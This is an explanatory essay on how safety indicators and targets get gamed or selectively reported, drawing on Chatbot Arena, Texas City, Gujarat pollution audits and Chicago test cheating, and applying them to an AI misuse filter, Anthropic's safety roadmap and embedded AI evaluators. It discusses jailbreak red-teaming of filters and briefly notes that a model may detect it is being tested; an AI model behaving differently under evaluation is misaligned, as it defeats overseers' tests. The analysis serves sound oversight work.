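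Private testing also gave developers more of the Arena's data, because visitors sent requests to each version. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of Arena and other data. When the Arena share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test made of Arena-style requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer with plenty of Arena data could therefore move up the ranking without making its model much better at anything else.

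Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores, so they can't say how much selection raised the published score of any Meta or Google model. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking. Testing several candidates and releasing the best is normal and sensible, and in the second experiment the version that scored 1,097 may really have been better. The bias comes from publishing the same score that was used to choose the winner. Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing, and suggest that the problems may have grown gradually out of concessions to large developers. They asked the operators to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

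#### What carries over to safety scores

Chatbot Arena measured which answers people liked, not whether a model was safe, but selecting the best of several results inflates safety scores in the same way. Suppose the company pays five contractors to attack its filter, each with 40 attempts, and the filter's true block rate is 65%. The highest of the five measured block rates will be about 74% on average. If the company publishes only that result, customers will think the filter is more effective than it is, even though the test was real and accurately reported.

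Selection may be harder to notice in safety testing. The private versions in Chatbot Arena answered requests from the public, so outsiders could count them. When a company tests its own filter in private, readers of its safety report can't know whether it ran the test once or a dozen times.

Singh and colleagues also note that the version on the public ranking was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use. The same gap would matter more for a safety score. If the company tests a strict version of the filter and then launches a looser one because users complained about blocked homework, the published score is for a version that nobody uses.

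### Wrong indicator, gamed indicator, selective reporting

The faults call for different remedies, so it's worth working out which one is present before trying to fix anything:

| Case | Main fault | Were the recorded figures accurate? | What would help to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | BP rewarded an indicator of the wrong hazard | Possibly not, but accurate ones would have misled too | Leaks, spills and overdue repairs |
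| English ambulances | Some services gamed a relevant indicator | Not in some services | Original call records, and how many patients survived |
| Chatbot Arena | Developers could publish the best of several scores | Yes, as far as anyone knows | The number of private tests and all their scores |

Auditing every injury record at Texas City would have given BP a more reliable measure of the wrong hazard. If the English government had dropped response times, it would have lost an indicator that mattered to patients, even though the main problem was how services recorded it. Checking individual Chatbot Arena scores would have found nothing wrong with them.

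An organisation can also have more than one of these faults. Ambulance response times were relevant but incomplete, because they left out what the crew did on arrival. If the filter team reports reaching 90%, the manager could ask for the original results, including any the testers excluded, and find out how many times the team ran the test. If both are in order, she still needs to know whether real attackers use the kinds of attack the testers planted.

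## Setting targets and deciding what depends on them

English ambulances probably did get faster under their target, so the filter team's manager has good reason to set one despite the risk of gaming. She should first decide whether a numerical target is the right way to control the work. Then she has to decide what kind of target to set, how people will know whether the team has met it, and what should happen if it hasn't.

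### What can the manager see?

Two classic works on organisations start from what managers can observe. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi asked which form of control suits each kind of work. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers could observe the work people do and whether they could observe its results. The second column below gives examples from Wilson, and the third combines advice from both works.

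| What managers can see | Wilson's example | Suitable control | Example from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work and its results | Collecting taxes | Reward results or supervise the work | Blocking known kinds of attack |
| Only the results | An army at war | Reward results and leave the methods to the staff | Contractors' attempts to break the filter |
| Only the work | An army in peacetime | Supervise procedure | Reading samples of conversations |
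| Neither | Police officers on patrol | Select people carefully, then rely on professional norms and the judgement of peers | Hunting for new kinds of attack |

A lot of safety work is like an army in peacetime, which can check that its soldiers train and its vehicles start but can't find out whether it would win a war.

In Ouchi's scheme, supervising procedure works only if somebody knows which actions produce the result, as in a factory that makes tin cans. The manager can see whether her reviewers read 2,000 random conversations a quarter. But that procedure would almost never turn up a harmful answer, so enforcing it strictly would achieve little.

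Ouchi used a research laboratory as his example of a workplace where managers can neither measure the results nor say which actions produce them. He thought such places depend on a "clan", a group whose members share values so thoroughly that they need little supervision. Hunting for new attacks is research of this kind. The manager can count hours and reports, but if an engineer finds nothing, she can't tell whether he followed a poor lead or there was nothing to find. She could hire people who are respected by other security engineers and give them protected time. She could also ask two engineers from another team to read the hunters' notes each quarter and say what they would have tried. This review is far from perfect, because peers may have the same blind spots as the hunters or hesitate to criticise a colleague.

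Work can move from one row to another. Before the testers planted requests, nobody could see how well the filter blocked even known attacks, so the manager could only have supervised procedure. Before settling for one of the lower rows, a manager should consider whether a test could make the results visible.

### A milestone, a level or a comparison

A *milestone* is something to finish by a date, such as a tool that detects attacks spread over several messages. It suits new kinds of work that have no sensible numerical target, and it is usually easy to tell whether it has been met. But a milestone is often just an activity indicator with a deadline, so the team in this example could meet it with a tool that hardly works.

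A *level* is a value of an indicator, such as blocking 90% of planted requests. It is closer to the safety property, but luck and the difficulty of the test also affect it. If the testers write 200 new requests, a filter that truly blocks 90% of such requests has only about a 56% chance of reaching the target, and one that blocks 85% has about a 3% chance. If this year's requests are harder than last year's, even a much better filter could fail.

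A *comparison* requires a method to do at least as well as a rival on the same cases. The filter team could run last year's filter and the current one on the same new requests, so that harder requests would affect both. The result wouldn't show whether either filter is good enough, since a filter can beat last year's and still let hundreds of attacks through. The comparison is also of little use if the rival is weak, and a team that chooses its own rival may pick a weak one.

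### What to write down before work starts

Whichever kind of target the manager chooses, she and the team should write down before the work starts what counts as meeting it, who will judge that and when, and under what conditions anyone may change the target. Like the definition of an indicator, these terms are hard to settle fairly once the results are in.

A good pass test lets two people with different opinions of the team reach the same verdict. "Make the filter more robust" is a poor test because any improvement would pass. The judge should be someone who loses nothing by saying the team missed its target. The conditions for changing a target matter a great deal in AI, because a sensible target in January may be pointless by June. The team could waste months on a target that nobody is allowed to change, but letting the team change it at will would mean that the target wouldn't constrain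 the team.

A small case from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a change to a target. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had completed its latest model evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ended. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains that the delay gave its teams time to draw out the models' abilities better, and that a longer interval avoids rushed work. This may well be right, since a late evaluation is better than a careless one, but the company doubled the limit just after exceeding it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the new rule is better or just more convenient. If the original policy had listed acceptable reasons for a longer interval, outsiders could have checked the change against them.

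### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of dated safety goals with a log of every change, alongside the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The table gives the goals that had a logged result after the update of 19 October 2026. The results come from the log on the roadmap's page (Anthropic, 2026), and the pass tests and dates come from *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), an archive of former versions.

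| Goal and target date | Pass test | Result | Judge, and what outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red-teaming (1 January 2027) | A report on whether the company's own method finds "more substantial" jailbreaks in aggregate than its bug bounty | Completed in October 2026. At least equal to the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, better in 23 | Anthropic; a summary of the comparison |
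| Start ambitious security projects (1 April 2026) | Select and begin one to three projects, each with further goals | Completed, with two projects | Anthropic; the descriptions of the projects |
| Isolated research environment, first phase (15 May 2026, later 30 September) | An inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines | "Broadly achieved" | Anthropic; a short description |
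| Provable inference (30 September 2026) | A prototype that ties a model's outputs to one particular set of weights | "Broadly achieved", with a prototype that runs on live outputs | Anthropic; a short description |
| Data retention (1 April 2026) | An internal report, then either a new goal or an announcement that there won't be one | Report completed on 29 March; no new goal | Anthropic; no public report |
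| Policy proposals (1 July 2026) | Develop and share a set of proposals | Logged as fulfilled on 8 July | Anthropic; the published proposals |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution (1 October 2026) | Keep the public Constitution current, review training data against it, and assess models' alignment | Retired on 19 October | Anthropic; the Constitution and published assessments |

*Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and the *Constitution* is the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave.

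#### Property or activity?

The red-teaming goal has the best evidence. Anthropic runs a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, and it wanted its own method to do at least as well as all the participants combined. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounty on eight questions, each against three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system came out ahead on all eight questions, and it needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty had taken weeks to months. Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because each question appears three times, but a system no better than the bounty would come out ahead on all eight questions only about one time in 256.

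This is a comparison target, so it shows that Anthropic has become better at finding holes in its filters, not that there are fewer holes. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the filters now fail, and a very successful attack tool could even mean that they are weak. The improvement makes the filters safer only if somebody fixes the holes the tool finds.

The comparison was also narrower than the goal, which covered chemical as well as biological weapons. The goal referred to the participants' collective abilities, but Anthropic compared its system with the best single entry for each question and filter. That comparison could miss a difference in variety, because a program might keep finding the same few methods when hundreds of people may find many. The criterion for passing was loose enough to allow all this, since "more substantial in aggregate" could mean better jailbreaks or more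 kinds of them. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account, which may resolve some of these doubts.

The isolated research environment tests how staff would work under extreme security, on networks cut off from the outside. Its first phase was meant to produce knowledge and seems to have done so. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. That is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to steal a model today. The word "broadly" also obscures the fact that the project was supposed to include physical security controls and the company put its effort elsewhere.

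Provable inference came closer to testing a safety property. It should reveal whether an intruder has altered a model, because outputs from altered weights would fail the check. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic, which caught one extremely rare and harmless fault. One catch shows that the check can work, but not how often it does. The company could measure that by deliberately swapping in altered weights.

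The data-retention goal measured only activity, so Anthropic could have met it in full without improving any safeguards. The company had promised a report on how changes to its retention of customers' data could improve its safeguards, and finished it three days early. It then had six weeks to set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and either decision would have met the test. It chose not to set one, saying that a major project on the subject was already under way and that other internal processes would keep up the pressure. That decision may have been sensible.

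As part of its alignment goal, Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the Constitution. The review found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later re-run also flagged nothing. Dropping a check that adds nothing is reasonable if the check can detect conflicts, but the log contains no record of testing this, for example by planting conflicting data in the sample.

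Anthropic also admits it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and says it retired the goal to reconsider which goals work best for alignment.

One part of that goal had already changed in July. Anthropic had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". It now counts the 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the updated version. The company calls this a clarification, but it also allows more time, as some ambulance services did by starting the clock late. Unlike those services, Anthropic announced the change and kept the old wording in its archive.

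#### Do goals without penalties do anything?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the roadmap's contents as public goals and "not hard commitments". Their public deadlines are meant to be a "forcing function" that gets departments to cooperate on work that may conflict with commercial priorities. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it. Its regular risk reports have to discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good.

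In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He mainly objects that Anthropic can change the contents at any time and also decides whether its own arguments for safety are strong enough, so everything depends on trusting the company. He does think the roadmap has some good details.

Williams and Freund make a similar complaint about self-grading in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which they wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, though the views are their own. They point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They still think the roadmap is valuable, because concrete near-term goals make it easier to judge whether the company's plans are realistic and how far it has got, and they hope other AI companies will publish roadmaps too. They also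 suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its goals, which seems a good idea for research whose results nobody can promise.

Attaching heavy consequences to a threshold can also discourage a company from declaring that it has been reached, which Anthropic gave as one reason for rewriting the policy. According to Williams and Freund, the old version could require very expensive safeguards, or even a pause in development, once a model reached a certain capability threshold. Less depends on the declaration in the new version, which weakens the incentive to avoid making it but also puts less pressure on the company to act. Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the loss of the pause commitment, then became more positive overall, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

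The log partly supports both sides. A company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to publish its old wording or admit that it had done less testing than it intended. But after eight months, Anthropic has not marked any goal as missed. It postponed the May deadline ten days before it was due, to free people for other security work, and retired the alignment goal 18 days after its target date. Both decisions may have been right, but if a company can postpone or retire a goal instead of recording a miss, a list with no misses is weak evidence that it does what it sets out to do. Anthropic could keep the original date in the record, mark the goal as missed, and explain why missing it was the better choice. Outside judges would also help.

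Two of Anthropic's remaining goals have criteria for success that could be stronger. For one, the company wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also says that security depends on the weakest link, which a strong majority could leave untouched. The other goal is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due in January 2027. The company will either publish a proposal or explain why it decided not to, so it can miss this goal only by doing neither.

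### Should anyone's pay depend on it?

After the Texas City explosion, the Baker panel recommended that BP tie a significant proportion of refinery managers' and supervisors' total pay to meeting process safety goals, along with a significant proportion of other workers' variable pay. This would have corrected the site's old bonus, which rewarded low injury rates.

In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins calls the proposal an important step forward, but he warns companies to be extremely careful about tying bonuses to counts of safety activity, because staff can complete more corrective actions after audits by fixing each problem less thoroughly. He writes that the Baker panel seemed unaware of this.

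Another problem with site-wide indicators is that many senior managers can't see how to influence them. A personnel manager may feel she has no control over gas leaks. But she can make sure safety-critical jobs are never short of staff, and Hopkins would put that in her performance agreement. He considers it vital to find such goals for personnel and finance managers, because investigators of major accidents routinely list overloaded staff and cost cutting among the causes. Operations and engineering managers can have site-wide indicators in their agreements, since they influence leaks and fires directly.

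He doesn't think personal goals need to be quantifiable. At one company he studied, the chief executive wrote several objectives for each manager who reported to him, some of them about safety, and later rated the manager on a four-point scale: meets most, achieves all, exceeds most, exceeds all. A rule fixed in advance determined the manager's pay from the rating. The managers could then set matching goals for their own subordinates, and so on down the company.

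This method suits work that nobody can measure well, where a bonus tied to a score should be small by the formula for incentive strength. A chief executive can ask how a manager kept the control room staffed, and can discount a result that came from cutting corners. But the method depends on a boss who understands the work and wants to hear bad news, and the same boss may be pressing everyone to cut costs. The rating scale also has no rating for a manager who misses most objectives. Hopkins offers the method as workable but gives no evidence that it reduced accidents.

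For the misuse filter, his approach would shift attention from the six engineers to people elsewhere in the company. The phone app bypassed the filter because another team launched it without checking. The head of that team has little influence over the planted-request score, but he can make sure no product launches until all its traffic passes through the filter. The finance director's goal could be to keep the testers' budget intact during a round of cuts.

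After years of security problems, Microsoft tied its leadership's pay to its security goals in 2024, according to Warren in *Microsoft overhaul treats security as 'top priority' after a series of failures*. Warren also reported that Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review later that year.

Linking executive pay to security could have a strong effect or almost none, depending on how much pay is at stake, what counts as good security, and who decides. A fall in pay doesn't show that security was the reason. When Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's pay dipped to $90.6 million, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, October 2026) attributed the dip to weaker Xbox revenue.

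The choice of measure matters here as much as it did at Texas City. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that the company has dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its highest-priority security work. That is a measure of activity, so if executives' bonuses depended on it, they could earn those bonuses just by reassigning people to security.

### Rewriting the filter team's target

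After working through the choices above, the manager might rewrite her target like this:

| | Original target | Rewritten target |
|---|---|---|
| Pass test | Block 90% of planted requests | On 600 new attack requests, a third of them spread over several messages, this year's filter lets through at least 20 fewer than last year's. It also blocks at most 10 more of 1,000 harmless requests |
| Judge | Nobody named | A tester in the security office, who doesn't know which version of the filter let each reply through |
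| Date | "By next year" | 30 September |
| Changes to the target | No rule | Allowed only if the company replaces the chat model or a new kind of attack appears. The security office has to agree, and the original stays on record with its result |
| Hunting for new attacks | Not mentioned | Two of the six engineers only hunt, and engineers from another team judge their work every quarter |
| What depends on it | The team's bonuses | A miss leads to a review of the causes within two weeks. Nobody's bonus depends on the score |

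Both versions of the filter face the same requests, so a harder set no longer makes the team look worse. Suppose last year's filter lets through 90 of the 600 requests (15%). Blocking 90% would mean 30 fewer misses, and the pass mark is 20 fewer, to allow for bad luck. If the two versions give different results on about 50 requests, a filter that had improved this much would pass the attack part of the test about 93% of the time, while one no better than last year's would pass less than 1% of the time.

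Passing would show only that the filter had improved, so the manager should also report the block rates of both versions. If last year's filter stopped 60% of the attacks and this year's stops 70%, the team has passed comfortably, but the 30% that still get through are a serious problem for the company.

The test takes more work than the old one because the testers have to write three times as many attack requests and run two filters. Moving two engineers off the work of raising the score will also slow the improvement that the test measures. This trade-off is worthwhile if new kinds of attack are the larger danger, which the manager has to judge without a measurement.

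She wanted a figure to help her decide whether six people are enough. Promising the team extra staff if it misses the target would give it a reason to miss, so the review should find out what went wrong before anyone discusses headcount. If the team missed because it had too few people, she can ask for more. If it missed because the new chat model gives attackers more options, the company may have to restrict what the model does until the filter improves.

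## Preventing and detecting gaming in a safety team

The filter team has reasons to want a good score on the manager's rewritten target, even though nobody's bonus depends on it. Its members want to look competent, and missing the target leads to a review. Schools, hospitals and regulators have tried several ways of making gaming harder, but none stops every kind of gaming, and each takes money or time or reduces goodwill.

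### Separating those who measure from those they measure

Engineers who test their own filter can raise its score by choosing easy attacks or by counting doubtful results in its favor. They can't do either if somebody else runs the tests. But an outsider who depends on the team's approval is not much better than the engineers themselves, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed.

Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions by an outside firm. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this system, which already had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the price of an audit was often lower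 than the cost of taking the readings.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and changed the rules for a random half of them:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements.
- Auditors knew there was a 20% chance that a technical agency would visit the plant unannounced and repeat the readings.
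- In the second year, auditors earned more if those repeat readings showed that their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms. The plants also reduced their pollution. The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

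The filter's tester could report to the security office and get her budget from there, while a second person re-judges a random fifth of her verdicts. The re-judging takes time, and a tester who reports to another office knows less about the filter's weak points than its engineers do. The engineers should therefore be able to suggest attacks but not veto any.

### Keeping test items secret

An independent tester can't stop a team from tuning its filter to attacks it has already seen. Schools have the same problem. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) cites research showing that when American schools attached consequences to a test, much of the rise in scores did not carry over to other tests of the same skills.

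The remedy is a held-out test, whose items the team never sees in advance. The testers can still disclose everything else, including the kinds of attack, the number of attempts and the rules for judging an answer. Bevan and Hood recommend something similar for public services and compare it to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are working or what speed triggers them.

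Secret items don't stay secret if the team can test against them as often as it likes, because each score reveals a little about them. The filter team could submit 20 versions and keep whichever scored highest by chance. Allowing only one official run a quarter would prevent that, and new items should replace at least some of the old ones each time. If a new attack takes half an hour to write, replacing all 200 takes 100 hours. Secrecy also doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, since a model may detect that it is being tested even if it hasn't seen the items.

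Engineers may object that they can't fix a weakness nobody shows them, which is a good argument against keeping the attacks secret permanently. After each official run, the testers can release the attacks that got through and write new ones for the next run. The team then gets its feedback a few weeks late.

### Pairing a count with a measure of quality

If the manager also counts the corrective actions the team closes, such as retraining the filter on a new kind of attack, the easiest way to close more is to do each one badly. She can discourage this by reporting a second figure beside the count, such as the share of closed actions that still work when tested 90 days later. Similarly, she should report the share of reviews done on time beside the share of planted conversations that the reviewers recognised.

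The second figure is more useful if it comes from someone other than the people being measured. In 2004–05, English hospitals officially dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but Bevan and Hood report that only 77% of patients in a survey said they were dealt with that quickly. The difference doesn't prove gaming, because patients may misremember or count from when they walked through the door, but it is large enough to justify checking the records.

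Pairing works only against gaming that makes the second figure worse, and a team can learn to game both. Pairing also doubles the number of figures, so it is best kept for the counts that people most want to raise.

### Auditing closed items at random

To find out how many closed actions are sham, an auditor has to check a sample of them. The auditor should draw the sample after the team has closed the items, so that the team can't do only the sampled ones properly. The auditor should test the fix itself, not the paperwork. If the action was to route the phone app's traffic through the filter, for example, the auditor can send a disallowed request from the app and see whether the filter blocks it.

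Suppose the team closed 100 actions, 5 of them are sham, and the auditor checks 10. The chance that the first one is genuine is 95/100. If it is, the chance for the second is 94/99, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 58%, so the auditor has a 42% chance of finding at least one sham. The table gives the chance for other cases:

| Items checked | 1 sham in 100 | 5 sham in 100 | 20 sham in 100 |
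|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 90% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 99% |
| 45 | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A small audit therefore detects widespread faking well but occasional faking poorly. Repeating the audit helps, since a team that fakes 5 of every 100 closures has an 88% chance of being caught at least once in a year of quarterly audits. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every faked closure she checks. If she recognises only half, the chance of detection in a single audit falls from 42% to 23%.

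The results also need careful reading, because a clean sample of 10 is compatible with as many as 24 sham closures in the hundred. A single sham closure in the sample could be the only one in the hundred or one of about 40, so it is sensible to check more items before considering punishment.

Auditors will mostly find mistakes rather than deliberate misreporting. When England's Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations in 2002, it found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at 3, according to Bevan and Hood. They also report that some hospitals, knowing when the government would measure their emergency waiting times, brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for that period.

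### Protecting people who report bad news

Colleagues often know about gaming that no sample would catch, such as an agreement to classify awkward misses as harmless. Whistle-blowers exposed some of the altered ambulance response times in England. Bevan and Hood also cite an observation that inspectors of American and Australian nursing homes rarely finish a visit without a useful tip from staff.

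A team can encourage people to report gaming by giving them a named contact outside their chain of command and recording what happened after each report. Managers also have to avoid punishing the first person who lowers the score. Investigations take time, and a false accusation can do harm.

Reporting is harder to protect when the information is confidential. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Such fear would do damage whatever the reason for the dismissals. Clear written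 rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would help both sides.

### Giving indicators an expiry date

Any indicator gets easier to game as people learn how it works. A filter's score also goes out of date as attackers change their methods, which is why Anthropic says on its roadmap page that it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

If an indicator has an expiry date, somebody has to argue for keeping it, so it doesn't stay in the report out of habit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version for audits of AI companies. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. The filter team's block rate could lapse after a year, or as soon as the company replaces the chat model.

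Such a rule would have helped with Anthropic's red-teaming goal. The company removed the goal after meeting it, so no dated goal now requires Anthropic to repeat the comparison when its filters or the attackers change.

Replacing an indicator breaks its trend, but the team can reduce the disruption by running the old and new versions side by side for two quarters. A team could also use an expiry date to drop an indicator that makes it look bad, so somebody outside the team should decide whether to drop it, and the last result should stay on record. There is little direct evidence that expiry dates reduce gaming, but they take little effort to use.

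### Three signs that a number is being gamed

One sign of gaming is that results bunch just on the passing side of a threshold. English ambulance services recorded a suspicious number of response times just under eight minutes, and in Gujarat the auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. Suppose the filter's target is 90% and it has scored between 90% and 91% for four quarters in a row. With 200 new requests each quarter, a filter whose true rate is 90% would score in that range in about 27% of quarters, and four times in a row less than 1% of the time.

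Bunching can have innocent causes. People finish work just before a deadline, staff round their figures, and a factory may clean its smoke only as much as the law requires. The gaming in Gujarat was clear because repeat measurements at the same plants came out higher than the original readings.

Another sign is a much better score on known test items than on held-out ones. Suppose a filter blocks 98% of 500 known attacks and 90% of 500 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, is:

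√(0.98 × 0.02/500 + 0.90 × 0.10/500) = 0.0148

The gap of 8 percentage points is 5.4 standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation. With only 50 items in each set, the same gap would be 1.7 standard errors and could quite plausibly be due to luck.

The held-out attacks may be harder, though. The team can check by running both sets on an old version of the filter, built before anyone had seen the known items. If the old version also does 8 points worse on the held-out set, the held-out attacks are probably harder. If it does equally well on both, the newer filter has probably been fitted to the known items. The engineers may have done this without any dishonesty, by fixing every failure they were shown.

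The last sign is that activity indicators improve while failures in use do not decrease. For example, the share of reviews done on time might rise from 80% to 99% while the security office still finds three harmful answers a quarter. The reviewers may be skimming, but it is also possible that attackers have improved, the office is searching harder, or the count is too small to show a real improvement.

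### How two economists caught cheating teachers

Since each sign has innocent explanations, it helps to look for two that rarely occur together unless somebody is cheating. If 5% of honest teams show one sign, 5% show another, and the two are unrelated, only 0.25% of honest teams will show both. Jacob and Levitt used this idea in *Rotten Apples* to look for teachers in Chicago's public schools who had changed their pupils' answers on standardised tests or given them the correct ones.

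Their first sign was a jump in scores that didn't last. They ranked each class's gain against those of other classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated:

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)²

A class with a rank of 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. A good teacher's class might also reach 0.95, but it scores only 1.15 if its pupils make ordinary progress (0.50) the next year.

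The second sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. They looked for blocks of identical answers that were unlikely to arise by chance, unusually similar answers across the class, similarity concentrated on a few questions, and pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Some of these patterns can also have innocent causes, such as a teacher spending a lot of time on one topic.

Suspicious answers and temporary jumps in scores were almost unrelated in honest classes, but the jumps were far more common among classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms a year. Cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms after the city attached more importance to the tests in 1996.

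They also tested their own method. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, it found little cheating, as it should. When they planted faults by altering answers themselves, it missed many of the moderate cases, so their estimate is probably too low.

#### The retest

The best evidence came in spring 2002, when the school system let the researchers choose classrooms for a second test. Three to four weeks after the first exam, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version and guarded the answer sheets closely. Of these, 76 were under suspicion and 41 were for comparison. The following year's scores didn't exist yet, so the researchers chose classes using gains and answer patterns from 2002. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

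| Why the class was chosen | Average change in reading score on the retest |
|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | −8.8 |
| An anonymous tip | −6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | A small rise |
| Random choice | −2.3 (reading and maths combined) |

Pupils knew that the retest didn't count and might not have tried as hard, but if that explained the falls, scores in the comparison classes would have fallen as well. Instead, more than 80% of the classes with both signs lost more points in reading than any class with large gains and normal answers. The results in maths were similar but less clear-cut.

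The statistical method would not have flagged any of the four classes that people reported anonymously, yet their scores fell by more than those of the randomly chosen classes. Four classes are too few to prove much, but the result supports keeping a channel for tips even where the statistics are good.

Chicago also shows how audits can damage trust. Principals at heavily targeted schools resisted, so officials limited the number of retests at each school, and in a few cases principals and parents refused. Random selection should cause less resentment, because nobody has to take it as an accusation. The retest also let honest teachers with large gains show that they had earned them. Nobody measured how staff felt afterwards, so it is unclear whether this made up for the resentment.

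A method like this works best on people who don't know about it. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients. Bevan and Hood discuss a later proposal to monitor death rates among family doctors' patients. Applied to old records, this monitoring would have identified Shipman in 1988. But they think he would have kept his patients' death rate below the threshold if he had known what it was.

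### Outside evaluators

Everyone inside a company may benefit from an easy test or from publishing only the best of several results. An outside evaluator can prevent both if it can choose what to examine, see the original records and publish what it finds. The usual objection is that the evaluator depends on its client for money and access. Gujarat's experience suggests that this dependence is a real problem and that better arrangements can greatly reduce it.

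However, evaluating an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, for which there is an agreed method that a second team can repeat. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, who says it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Even a completely independent evaluator may therefore not know what a clean result means.

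#### Proposals for auditing AI companies

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including their security and how they make decisions, and not just finished models. They define four levels of assurance. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

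Several of their proposals resemble the changes in Gujarat. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body would audit the auditors, much as the technical agency repeated the readings. They also call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the authors work for organisations that could gain business from these proposals, including METR and Apollo Research, but the evidence from Gujarat supports this part of their case.

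#### What happened to the promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, independent experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports.

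According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. The choice was awkward because a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

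METR followed on 15 October, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms in some detail. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports the terms for Apollo.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
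| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Excludes customer data, legally privileged exchanges and, usually, model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and conversations with researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto and can remove only material in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
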